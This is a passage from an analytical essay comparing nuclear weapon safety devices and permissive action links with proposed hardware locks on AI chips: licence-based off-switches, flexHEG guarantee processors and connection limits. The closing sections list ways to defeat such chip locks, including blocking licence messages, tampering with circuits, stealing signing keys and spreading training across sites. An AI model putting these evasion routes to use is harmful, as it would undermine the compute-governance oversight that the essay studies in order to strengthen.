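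Modern designs use two strong links. The first responds to a signal that represents a deliberate human decision to use the weapon. The second responds to a signal that the weapon's environmental sensors send only after they detect a real flight. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, the sensors check conditions such as the period of free fall, acceleration, temperature and pressure, which must fall within set limits and occur in the right sequence. A missile warhead in an overturned lorry has not gone through a launch, so its second strong link should stay disconnected even if something has defeated the first.

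No switch can survive every fire, so the weapon also contains a *weak link*, a part that it needs to detonate and that fails permanently before the strong links do. It can be a capacitor in the firing circuit that stops working at a certain temperature. Designers put it close to the strong links so that both get equally hot. Wolfgang compares the two to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before the lock might soften.

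Wolfgang also works through an accident in stages. A power line falls on a warhead during transport, and the damage bypasses an ordinary safety switch. The two strong links still keep the current out. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, so together they meet the one-in-a-million criterion. Then fuel from the vehicle catches fire. As the heat rises, nobody can be sure that the strong links will hold, but the weak link has already failed, so the warhead cannot detonate.

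### The unique signal

The strong link has to distinguish an order from any electrical activity an accident produces. In the usual design, the order is a *unique signal* of 24 events, each either type A or type B. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, explain that an event could be one of two voltages, or a push or pull on a rod. A part of the strong link called the *discriminator* holds the correct pattern, typically as steel teeth. The discriminator moves forward one step after each correct event. At the first wrong event, it locks in the safe position, and nobody can reset it remotely.

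There are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible patterns. If an accident generated As and Bs at random with equal probability, it would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching the right pattern on a single try.

Spray and Cooper warn that accidents are often not random in this way. Suppose the pattern were 23 As followed by one B. A fault that produced A with probability 23/24 each time would match it with probability (23/24)^23 × 1/24, or about 1 in 64. An alternating pattern of As and Bs would be even worse, because a live wire swinging between two others might produce it almost automatically.

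They therefore choose patterns that a regular process is unlikely to produce. The pattern has 12 As and 12 Bs, so a fault that favours either one is less likely to match it than a random process is. The pairs AA, AB, BA and BB are as equally common as possible, no event occurs more than four times in a row, and the pattern is neither periodic nor symmetrical. For one example pattern, their formula puts the chance of a match at no more than about 1 in 8 million, even if each event depends on the one before. More complicated faults could be more likely to match. Spray and Cooper allow for hidden weaknesses that make a match 100 or even 1,000 times as likely, which would raise the chance for the example pattern to about 1 in 80,000 or 1 in 8,000. They want a whole safety subsystem to fail less than once in 1,000 to 10,000 cases, so 1 in 8,000 would meet the looser end of that range but not the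 stricter one.

The pattern would be useless if the aircraft's computer stored all of it, because one short circuit might then send all 24 events. Spray and Cooper therefore require the equipment between the crew's controls and the strong link to pass on one event at a time and store none of the pattern. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988), another Sandia report, models how dependence between events can make an accidental match more likely. For training and tests, Spray and Cooper recommend a regular pattern (ABB repeated eight times), so that a rehearsal cannot leave the real one stored in the system.

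The pattern is usually unclassified, because publishing it does not make a fire more likely to produce it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, calls the mechanism "a safety system, not a security system". The strong link would accept the published pattern from anyone with access to the weapon and the right equipment, so a coded lock is needed to stop them.

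Because the device locks up at the first wrong event, a single garbled event in a valid order turns the weapon into a dud. Some delivery systems must also be able to return a weapon to its safe state after the crew has committed it. For these, Sandia built strong links that a crew can reset remotely. A reset allows another attempt, but it also gives a persistent fault repeated chances to match the pattern. One such device therefore uses 47 events instead of 24, which multiplies the number of patterns by 2^23, or about 8.4 million. Spray and Cooper assume that a fault might last 30 days. If all patterns are equally likely, a fault that produced three patterns a second for that long would have no better chance of a match than a single attempt at 24 events.

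### What safety cost in reliability

Every strong link has to work when the order comes, so adding one makes a wrongful block more likely. The Army made this objection in the late 1950s, when Sandia wanted to add environmental sensors to missile warheads.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, list the military's requirements for a warhead in order of priority, and the first four are nuclear safety, size and weight, protection against scattering plutonium, and operational reliability. Yet the new safety system, which entered the stockpile in 1977, was in only about half of American weapons in 1990. Weaver says the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for such drastic changes to existing weapons. In the 1980s, safety experts wanted the W88 warhead for the Trident submarine missile to use a high explosive that is much harder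 to set off by accident. Burr writes that the Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads per missile.

Poor safety can also make weapons less available. Around 1958, scientists realised that the new B28 bomb might not be one-point safe. Miller and colleagues report that production slowed drastically and that Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The bomb would have worked, but the military considered it too dangerous to deploy normally. A safer design brought it back into use, which helped meet both the "always" and the "never" demands.

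The W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had the opposite problem. Livermore, the laboratory that designed it, had not managed to make it inherently one-point safe before the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and the moratorium ruled out the tests needed to develop a better design. So Livermore added a mechanical safing device, which had to complete an arming operation before the warhead could detonate properly. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, but in the W47, corrosion eventually stopped the device from arming fully in many of the warheads inspectors sampled. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing with age. They don't give a percentage or the year inspectors found the problem.

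Miller and colleagues, who worked at Livermore, were arguing against further limits on nuclear testing. The W47 suits their argument because the moratorium led to the device and fixing the problem required a nuclear test. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* reviewed the problems with 14 warhead designs that people often cited against a test ban, and still found that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified. But the dispute was mainly about what such problems implied for a ban. Livermore had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure in its own warhead, so the basic account is credible, though the extent of the failure remains unclear.

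The W47 shows how a device that does well on the never demand can fail badly on the always demand. The corroded mechanism stuck in the safe position, so no accident revealed the fault. Nearly identical warheads were ageing in the same way, and a submarine crew with orders to fire could not have rebuilt them. Livermore replaced the primary, the fission stage that starts the explosion, with one that was one-point safe by design. The new warhead needed no safing device that could stick, so reliability improved without any loss of one-point safety. The conflict between the two demands came from the designs available during the moratorium, and a better design largely removed it.

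### Which conditions the engineering changed

Safety engineering weakened the second of the four conditions for a dilemma the most: that the device can mistake a forbidden use for a permitted one. A ready/safe switch could not distinguish a shorted wire from an order, but a unique signal almost always can. By 2012, specialists seemed fairly satisfied with the results. Participants in a workshop that year for weapon scientists, officials and outside experts were "not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which co-sponsored the workshop.

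The weak link eased the fourth condition, that nobody can repair either error in time. It is designed to turn a burning weapon into a dud, which does little harm if commanders know about the fire and have other weapons, but they might not know. In 2008, a maintenance crew at a Wyoming missile silo discovered that a fire had destroyed cables to the missile five days earlier. The warhead was undamaged, but the delay shows how a weapon could become useless without anyone noticing. In normal service, the fourth condition still holds in full, as the W47 showed.

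The first condition is that permitted and forbidden uses pass through the same component. One-point safety by design partly removed this condition, because no part has to move out of the way before the weapon can work. The condition still holds for the rest of the firing system, where a stuck strong link blocks a valid order.

These devices left the third condition, that the authoriser may be unreachable or refuse, unchanged, because none of them checks whether the president has given an order. A rogue crew that arms its weapon properly sends the same 24 events as a crew acting on a valid order, so the strong link lets both through.

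## How permissive action links blocked unauthorised use, and what they cost in readiness

In February 1961, officials briefed Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, on the safety of American nuclear weapons in Europe. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes an allied base where two fighter-bombers carrying American bombs stood ready to take off within five minutes. Four guards stood outside the fence. One American serviceman inside it had custody of both bombs, and an American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, said that the allied force could clearly fly off with the bombs if it chose to, and concluded that the American military had been operating illegally.

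A strong link would not have stopped the pilots. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who worked on strategic weapons, described a partial remedy already in use on American bombers. The order to attack included something the crew had to apply to the weapon, and newer weapons would not work without it. Stern called this a "permissive link" and said the same principle could apply in Europe. The group also discussed a lock that would need separate signals from the United States, the host country and NATO's supreme commander in Europe. This would have been a *quorum*, a rule that a set number of keyholders must agree before a lock opens. The plan Wiesner gave Kennedy the next year had no such rule.

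### What Kennedy ordered

Wiesner set out the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. Kennedy attached it to his order of 6 June, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160).

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
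3. Prevent unauthorised use "by our own or allied military forces" during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures already partly met the first aim. No available lock could fully achieve the fourth, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

The plan called for simple equipment. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened when it received a preset number. On bombs that were hard to convert, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. The plan had nothing for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so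 small that a lock was hard to fit, even though it might have been among the weapons closest to the enemy.

Wiesner gave Kennedy five alternatives:

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
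| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The same, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose Alternative V and also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

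Installation almost certainly continued after September 1962, three months after the order, although some later accounts say it was complete by then. Wiesner expected even the smallest programme to take until June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks, and the American commander there had orders to destroy them rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme a status that would hardly have been necessary if the work was over. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs through public documents, found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. Other accounts say that the shorter-range weapons were not all locked until about 1976, which seems more plausible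 than any date in the early 1960s.

### Allies, invaders and American crews

Writers disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, says they were meant to keep control of weapons that were physically in allied hands, and to let the army place weapons near the West German border, where invading troops might capture them. He says the purpose "had nothing to do with our own launch officers", and argues that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to pay for locks against the American military. Congress did worry about the allies, especially France, which it considered politically unstable. The Soviet Union was extremely afraid of German access to nuclear weapons.

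The evidence on allied custody supports Bellovin. The bombs behind the fence were a case of allied custody, and Wiesner's first three alternatives covered only weapons for allied forces. These weapons are also the closest nuclear parallel to a chip lock under a treaty, because one state held them and another authorised their use, although the two were allies, not rivals.

Bellovin is probably right that capture mattered to the Pentagon, but it was the threat that Wiesner said the locks of 1962 could not fully guard against. An army that captured a locked bomb could not use it immediately, but its engineers might get around the lock later.

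Bellovin's claim is weakest for American personnel. Wiesner explicitly included American forces in his third aim, and wrote that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons" in times of tension or combat. Kennedy's choice also suggests that the allies were not the only concern. He could have locked every weapon meant for allied forces for $10.2 million, but he committed another $13.2 million, more than half the total, to locking weapons meant for American forces. Some of those were in West Germany, where an invading army might have captured them. But Alternative V added weapons in Britain and on American carriers, which no ally held and a Soviet army was unlikely to capture.

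Diplomacy may explain part of this, since locking only the allied weapons would have shown distrust of the allies. Kennedy told his defense secretary to consult the State Department about the political problems of treating the two groups of weapons. But concern about unauthorised use by Americans probably played a part too. Bellovin himself says PALs dealt with the danger of a junior officer firing out of desperation. His claim holds better for the crews of long-range missiles on American soil, whom the 1962 order did not cover.

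### Blocking the one path

The design of PALs is secret, and after years of research Bellovin said, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work". But the general principles are public, and he sums up the most important one as advice to designers of any access control: "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it".

In a nuclear weapon, the path to block is the supply of electrical energy to the detonators, because every ordinary detonation needs that energy. A lock on the aircraft's bomb release would not stop someone who took the bomb off the aircraft. A 1961 prototype design put a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver kept current from flowing through critical arming circuits until it received the right signal. One 1950s bomb had 92 detonators, so locking their individual wires would have needed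 92 switches, but a single switch further back along the path could cut power to them all.

The designer deliberately makes permitted and forbidden uses depend on the same switch (condition 1), because a thief could use any second way to arm the weapon. But this leaves a crew with a valid order no other way to arm it if the switch sticks or the code is wrong.

A thief can try to find the code or bypass the lock. Bypassing early PALs was possible, though Bellovin says it was difficult. Designers then buried the lock deeper in the weapon, and some gave it false markings so that a person without the manual would not recognise it. From 1961, scientists at Livermore worked on making the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with the lock. In later designs, a protective skin surrounds the critical parts, and breaking through it permanently damages the weapon. This partly met Wiesner's fourth aim.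 Specialists in the 1980s believed that even someone with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code, though outsiders cannot check that claim.

The skin can also cause a wrongful block. It reportedly senses X-rays, because a thief might use them to look inside the weapon. But nuclear explosions release much of their energy as X-rays, and military planners have considered using these X-rays to disable incoming warheads. A skin that reacted too readily would make its own warhead easier to disable this way.

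### The odds of a guess

PALs have changed a great deal since the 1960s. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a thief guesses the code in ten different tries, if every code is equally likely. Ten is an invented figure, since the real limits on tries are secret and the earliest locks had none.

| Type | Digits | Main features | Chance in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3 at first | Mechanical; longer codes later let two people know half each | 1 in 100 |
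| Category A | 4 | For missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category B | 4 | For bombs; the crew can enter, check or change the code remotely; later models limit tries | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C | 6 | Limits the number of tries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Category D | 6 | Accepts several codes, for arming, training or disabling the weapon | 1 in 100,000 |
| Category F | 12 | Similar to D, with a much longer code | 1 in 100 billion |

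Public sources differ on some details, such as whether Category A took four digits or five. The new types replaced the old ones slowly. According to Bellovin, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

Limiting the number of attempts matters most when the code is short. A thief who could enter one code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 14 hours. Trying every six-digit code would take 58 days, and every twelve-digit code about 158,000 years. With a twelve-digit code, the limit adds almost nothing against guessing by hand, though it might still help against a thief who knows part of the code or has built a faster way to enter codes.

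The limit on attempts would rarely stop a crew that has the right code but mistypes it. If a nervous crew has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each digit wrong, it will enter a twelve-digit code correctly about 89 per cent of the time (0.99^12). The chance of ten failures in a row is then about 1 in 3 billion.

A wrong code sheet is far more dangerous. If a clerk has swapped two digits, a crew that types perfectly will fail every time. The crew may blame its typing and keep trying, and at the tenth attempt the lock permanently disables the weapon. The lock responds to this crew as it would to a thief, because both are entering wrong codes (condition 2). If one sheet in a thousand contained such a mistake, b would be at least 0.001, however well the hardware worked. All the weapons that relied on the same faulty sheet would also be lost together.

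Permanent disablement also makes condition 4 worse. A crew with a wrong code could otherwise wait for a corrected one, but a disabled weapon has to go back to the factory, which is hopeless in a war. The simplest precaution is to test the codes in peacetime, which Category B locks made possible without arming the weapon. The tests have to be repeated because, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive notes, authorities usually change the codes on a regular schedule, and after any change the code on the sheet may not match the one in the lock. A crew could also have orders to stop after two failures and ask for help, if it can still reach someone.

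### Why the military objected, and what won it over

Bellovin writes that the military strongly opposed permissive action links because officers resented the suggestion that nobody could trust them and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. Even the name was sensitive, and "permissive" replaced the original "prohibited". Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy, whom they thought too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

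The worry about reliability was reasonable. At the 1961 briefing, Stern said that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top command posts and so prevent the order to attack from being sent. The military was not troubled by this because it assumed that aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, would know that a war was on and attack anyway. A coded lock would stop them from doing so without the code. Wiesner also mentioned a site in Europe with a four-hour communication delay. If a code had to travel by the same route, the weapons there would stay locked for four hours after it was sent.

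Stern thought the fallback was bad because uncoordinated commanders would miss many targets and one might start a war by mistake. Lincoln Air Force Base was 40 miles from Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha. If a bomb went off by accident at the airfield next to the headquarters, a commander at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviet Union had attacked.

In 1962 Wiesner answered the military by treating the hardware and the code as separate questions. He believed there was general agreement that such a simple device would not reduce the weapon's inherent reliability. The weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive, but he called this "a communication and management problem". In the simplest arrangement, headquarters could send the code the same way it sent the order to fire, and without some way to send that order it could have no control anyway.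 Officials could also decide who held the code. If necessary, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the earlier readiness along with the earlier lack of control.

The generals could therefore accept a lock whose strictness the government could adjust. A high headquarters could hold the code in peacetime and send it to the field in a crisis. This eases condition 3, that the authoriser may be unreachable, but only if somebody releases the code while messages are still getting through. Releasing it also brings back much of the risk the lock was meant to remove. Later PALs helped a little, because a crew could relock a weapon or change its code after the crisis.

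Bellovin thinks the generals finally accepted the locks because they could then place weapons further forward. NATO could not hold the West German border against a massive armoured attack, but for political reasons it could not admit that it might retreat. The Pentagon's solution was to use small nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and land mines, which were useful only if front-line units had them. Locks let the army keep the weapons with those units at less risk of the enemy capturing working ones in the first hours of a war.

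Locks therefore improved readiness in one way while reducing it in another. An unlocked weapon in a guarded depot far behind the front may arrive too late, whereas a locked one at the front can be used as soon as the code arrives. It is less clear whether the arrangement made anyone safer. Wiesner had told Acheson that using such weapons in Europe was not feasible, because it was bound to lead to escalation. If he was right, the locks made each weapon safer but encouraged the army to put more of them where a war might start.

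### Eight zeros on the Minuteman

The Minuteman was the main American land-based long-range missile from the 1960s. NSAM 160 did not cover it, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got coded locks, but it is an open question whether the locks did anything before 1977.

The locks on Minuteman missiles did not block unauthorised use, according to Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. According to Blair, the command worried much less about unauthorised launches than about a lock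 interfering with a wartime order. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, learned this from Blair decades later and said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with passages from the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual says that the switches for the code "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Blair points out that the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position that crews would change before firing. The 1978 checklist, by contrast, told crews to insert an unlock code. He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which says that the command had to end the launch centre's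 independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre.

The official history is the best evidence, because it records that the working code was kept inside the launch centre, whatever its digits were. Blair is very probably right on the main point, though the Air Force's sentence might still be true on a narrow reading, since no crew ever fired a Minuteman in war. Before 1977 the crew was both holder and authoriser for this lock, so a missing code could not wrongly block a launch, and the lock offered no protection against a crew that wanted to launch.

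Two officers still had to turn keys placed several metres apart within a few seconds of each other. Lewis and Tertrais say in *The Finger on the Button* (2019) that a launch normally takes four people, two in each of two launch centres, though in some circumstances one centre can launch up to 50 missiles. But Bellovin has read that launch officers commonly worked out how one person could turn both keys using a spoon and a piece of string.

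Accounts of why the command changed the system differ. Blair at first linked the change to his own warnings, including a 1977 article on how terrorists might seize a launch centre, and Bellovin also credits him. The official history that Blair later quoted attributes it to staffing. The command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and it would make their shifts bearable by letting one officer sleep while the other kept watch. A code from outside would compensate for having only one officer awake. Blair's warnings may have helped, but only the staffing explanation is supported by a document. From then on, the code came in the launch order. It restrained only the crews, since Bellovin notes that senior officers had access to it.

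Bellovin objects to Blair calling these locks PALs. In Bellovin's usage, a PAL is part of the weapon, inside the tamper barrier, while the Minuteman lock controlled the launcher. This objection does not affect Blair's claim about the zeros. With a working code, the launcher lock could stop a rogue crew from launching the missile, but a thief who removed the warhead would not need the code and would only have to get past the warhead's own safety devices.

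Some forces have used both permissive action links (PALs) and a separate lock on weapon release. On B-1 bombers on alert, for example, ground staff unlocked the PALs before take-off, but the crew still needed a code to release the weapons. This spared the crew from unlocking each warhead in flight while keeping a safeguard against an unauthorised attack.

### Forces that relied on people

In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union. Bellovin says the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people", with the military, the KGB and a political officer sharing control. Other accounts say the Soviet Union later developed a similar system. Both accounts can be true, since the Soviets could have refused the American design and built their own. Lewis and Tertrais list Russia, the United States, France and Pakistan among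 the countries known to have coded controls that unlock missiles or warheads. Neither account suggests that Moscow adopted American locks, and a government has an obvious reason not to let a rival supply them. Even Pakistan, an American partner, feared that such locks would contain a hidden off-switch.

American missile submarines went without coded locks longer than the country's other nuclear forces. In about 1997, some 35 years after NSAM 160, they received devices that prevent a launch without a coded order from outside the submarine, according to Lewis and Tertrais. Until then, the main barrier to an unauthorised launch was the number of people who had to cooperate. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on Trident submarines, still relied on this in 2007, when its Ministry of Defence said that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant to the SSBN domain" (submarines that carry nuclear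 ballistic missiles) because so many participants had to act together.

A submarine's isolation makes a lock less useful and more harmful to readiness. No ally has custody of the weapons and no army can overrun them, so two of the threats that led to PALs hardly exist at sea. But the code to unlock them would have to reach the submarine by radio. Extremely low frequencies can reach a submerged submarine, but Bellovin puts their speed at one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send on its own. A full American launch message, reportedly about 150 characters, would take roughly 13 hours. A submarine can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but it is easier to find there.

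Slow radio is the smaller problem, because the crew needs an order with or without a lock, and the code can travel with it. The greater danger is that nobody is left to send either. British prime ministers write each submarine captain a letter with instructions for that case. If the missiles needed a code from London, a captain whose letter said to retaliate could not obey. Condition 3 is therefore much more serious for a submarine than for an air base in West Germany, where an officer nearby could hold the code.

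The ministry's argument about numbers works well against one rogue officer. If a launch needs four people, and each would independently join an unauthorised attempt with a probability of 1 in 100, the chance that all four would join is 1 in 100 million. But a crew's judgements are far from independent. The officers train together, answer to the same captain and lose radio contact at the same time, so they may all wrongly conclude at once that an attack has destroyed their country, much as Stern feared the commander who saw a mushroom cloud over Omaha would. A lock that needs an outside code stops a mistaken crew even if it is unanimous, but it also stops a crew that is right about the attack if nobody is alive to send the code.

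## How a chip lock would work

A lock on an AI chip, like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, would have to stay shut until permission arrived from outside, because the chip's holder can block any other message.

### Why the lock must be a dead-man's switch

Suppose two states agree to limit training, and each builds a receiver into its chips so that the other can shut them down with a signed command. One state starts a forbidden training run in its own data centre, and the other sends the command. But the first state controls the data centre's cables, power and building, so it can keep the run going by disconnecting the data centre from the internet, or by filtering out the command and letting everything else through.

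Petrie makes the same argument about chips in unknown places. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected, so the lock has to be a *dead-man's switch*, which shuts a device off unless permission keeps arriving. Some trains have a pedal like this that applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. Someone who blocks all messages to a chip with this lock also blocks the permission, so the chip stops.

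A lost message leads to a wrongful release with a stop command and a wrongful block with a dead-man's switch. A state that plans a forbidden run will block the message on purpose, so only the dead-man's switch restrains it. If messages got lost only by accident, the stop command might be the better choice. The dead-man's switch also stops the chips of holders who obey the rules whenever permission doesn't arrive, whether the authoriser has refused it or a storm has brought down a cable. It thus builds in the third condition for a dilemma, that the authoriser may be unreachable or may refuse.

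The crew of a nuclear weapon needs the code only once, because the weapon can be used only once, but a chip may run for years. If its holder received a permanent release for a permitted job, they could later use it for a forbidden one, so the permission has to run out. Petrie's design does this by counting operations. Leaving the chip idle for a month uses up no permission, but training a model does. An expiry date would need a clock that the holder could not stop or set back, which is hard to guarantee inside a machine the holder owns.

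### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Every block controls a simple operation the chip needs. One block might perform additions, and another might send packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. If any block stops working, the chip's results are wrong.

Each block goes through the same steps independently of the others:

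1. When the power comes on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero, and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a fresh random number and sends it out of the chip. The chip's owner forwards the number to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence, which the owner passes back to the chip.
4. The block checks the signature with a *public key* that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A public key can check signatures but cannot make them.
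5. If the signature is valid and belongs to the number the block sent out, the allowance rises by a set amount.
6. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls until another licence arrives.

Without the random number, an owner could save one licence and use it forever. The number has 128 bits. Petrie estimates that even after a million chips have renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the chance that a new number matches one from an old licence is about 1 in 10^25. The owner carries the messages in both directions but need not be trusted, because any change to a licence invalidates its signature. Anyone who takes the chip apart finds only the public key, which is not secret.

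A licence covers an amount of computation, whatever its purpose, because the block counts operations without detecting whether they belong to a permitted training run. In the main design, the random number also does not identify the chip that produced it, so an owner could declare 1,000 chips, ask for licences, and use some of the licences on other chips that accept the same key. The authoriser could still cap the owner's total computation by counting the licences it issued, but would need some other way to learn which chips did the work. In one of Petrie's variants, the block builds its request from its own serial number and a counter, which would help identify the chips.

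The blocks would take up little room. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that comes to 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of them. The licences would be small too. One common kind of signature takes 64 bytes, so a full set of 10,000 licences for one chip would fit in less than a megabyte. If 100,000 such chips renewed their licences daily, the authoriser would have to sign a billion licences a day, or about 12,000 a second, which a modest number of machines could handle.

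Petrie wants so many blocks because an attacker would have to get past nearly all of them without damaging the parts of the chip those blocks control. This reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Suppose an attacker could disable any one block without damage 999 times out of 1,000. If all 10,000 had to be disabled this way and the attempts were independent, only about one chip in 22,000 would end up both unlocked and working.

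Because a shared flaw could open all the blocks at once, Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that need no random number generator, some that use a different type of cryptography, and some that use no cryptography. The redundancy can also interfere with permitted work, since any one of the 10,000 blocks could wrongly stay shut.

Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips seems reasonable if the forbidden training runs are of 10^26 FLOP, because that many chips of the early 2020s, sharing the work perfectly, would need nine or ten months for one run. The threshold would be far too lax for a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, because the same chips could finish a run of that size in three days. Faster chips would shorten both times.

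### What an attacker could try

An attacker could reuse an old licence or forge a new one, which the random number and the signature are meant to prevent. An attacker could also interfere with the circuits, by disturbing a check while it runs or by physically altering the chip. Petrie's main defence against such interference is the number of blocks. An alteration that took an hour per block would take more than a year of continuous work on one chip, and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Finally, an attacker might arrange a computation so that it avoided every part the blocks control. To prevent this, the designers would have to check the chip's layout to make sure that each path for data or computation ran through several blocks.

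Someone involved in designing or making the chips could also add a hidden weakness. To detect this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in 100 had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. Both parties to a treaty would want such inspections. The state relying on the lock would look for a secret way around it, while the state holding the chips would look for a secret way to shut them down or copy data from them, much as Pakistan feared a hidden off-switch in American weapon locks. Petrie lists protection against both kinds of misuse among the design's goals.

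All the blocks depend on the authoriser's secret keys. A thief who had them could issue unlimited licences, causing wrongful releases, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, causing wrongful blocks. Using a different key for each batch of chips limits the damage from a theft. Keeping backups in several places makes it harder to destroy every copy, but it also gives thieves more copies to steal.

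How much confidence the design deserves depends on the attacker. Petrie's main case is a secret private project with hardware experts and about a billion dollars. A state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds would be harder to defend against, because it may have undisclosed knowledge of cryptography, long experience of physical attacks and people inside the factories. A domestic regulator worried about theft may be right to plan for the private project, but a lock used to enforce a treaty between rivals would have to withstand a state from the start.

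### Four other designs

An earlier proposal by Petrie puts the licence check in *firmware*, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. Petrie presents this as the fastest way to get an off-switch with some backing in hardware, because it relies on security features that chips already have. As with the embedded off-switch, a chip without a current licence will not run. But the check takes place at only a few points, so a sophisticated physical attack on one of them might be enough to defeat it. A manufacturer might be able to send the lock to existing chips as an update, but the holder would still have to install it, and a holder who can block a stop command can also block an update.

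*Programmable guarantees*, which their designers call flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), have no fixed default. A separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions to the chip and all data going in or out. The rules loaded into that processor determine what the chip may do. One rule might allow any job below a set number of FLOP and require a licence only for larger ones. Most users would then never need the authoriser, so the third condition for a dilemma would apply only to large jobs. For this to work, the processors on thousands of chips would have to jointly count every operation exactly once.

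The dead-man's-switch argument also applies to the rules. If the parties later agree on a lower limit, a holder who prefers the old one can keep the new rules from reaching the chip. The old rules therefore need their own expiry date, after which the chip stops or falls back to stricter rules.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this design with the embedded off-switch. The off-switch's blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the whole surface of the chip. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose and protect, but the whole lock depends on it. It may also slow the chip down, since all the chip's data has to pass it. Ansari finds no published work that settles by how much.

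A *connection limit* would restrict large training runs, which need many chips in constant contact. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of partners and would have slow links, or none, to all others. Any job that fits within a group would be allowed by default. With groups of 256 chips of the kind described earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one group about 31 years. If the groups are permanent, nobody has to issue licences, so no outage in a licensing system can stop work. But nobody can permit a larger run either, even one that all parties want. The limit works only while training across slow links is impractical. Ansari counts distributed training, in which developers spread one run over separate sites, among the main threats to governing AI through its hardware.

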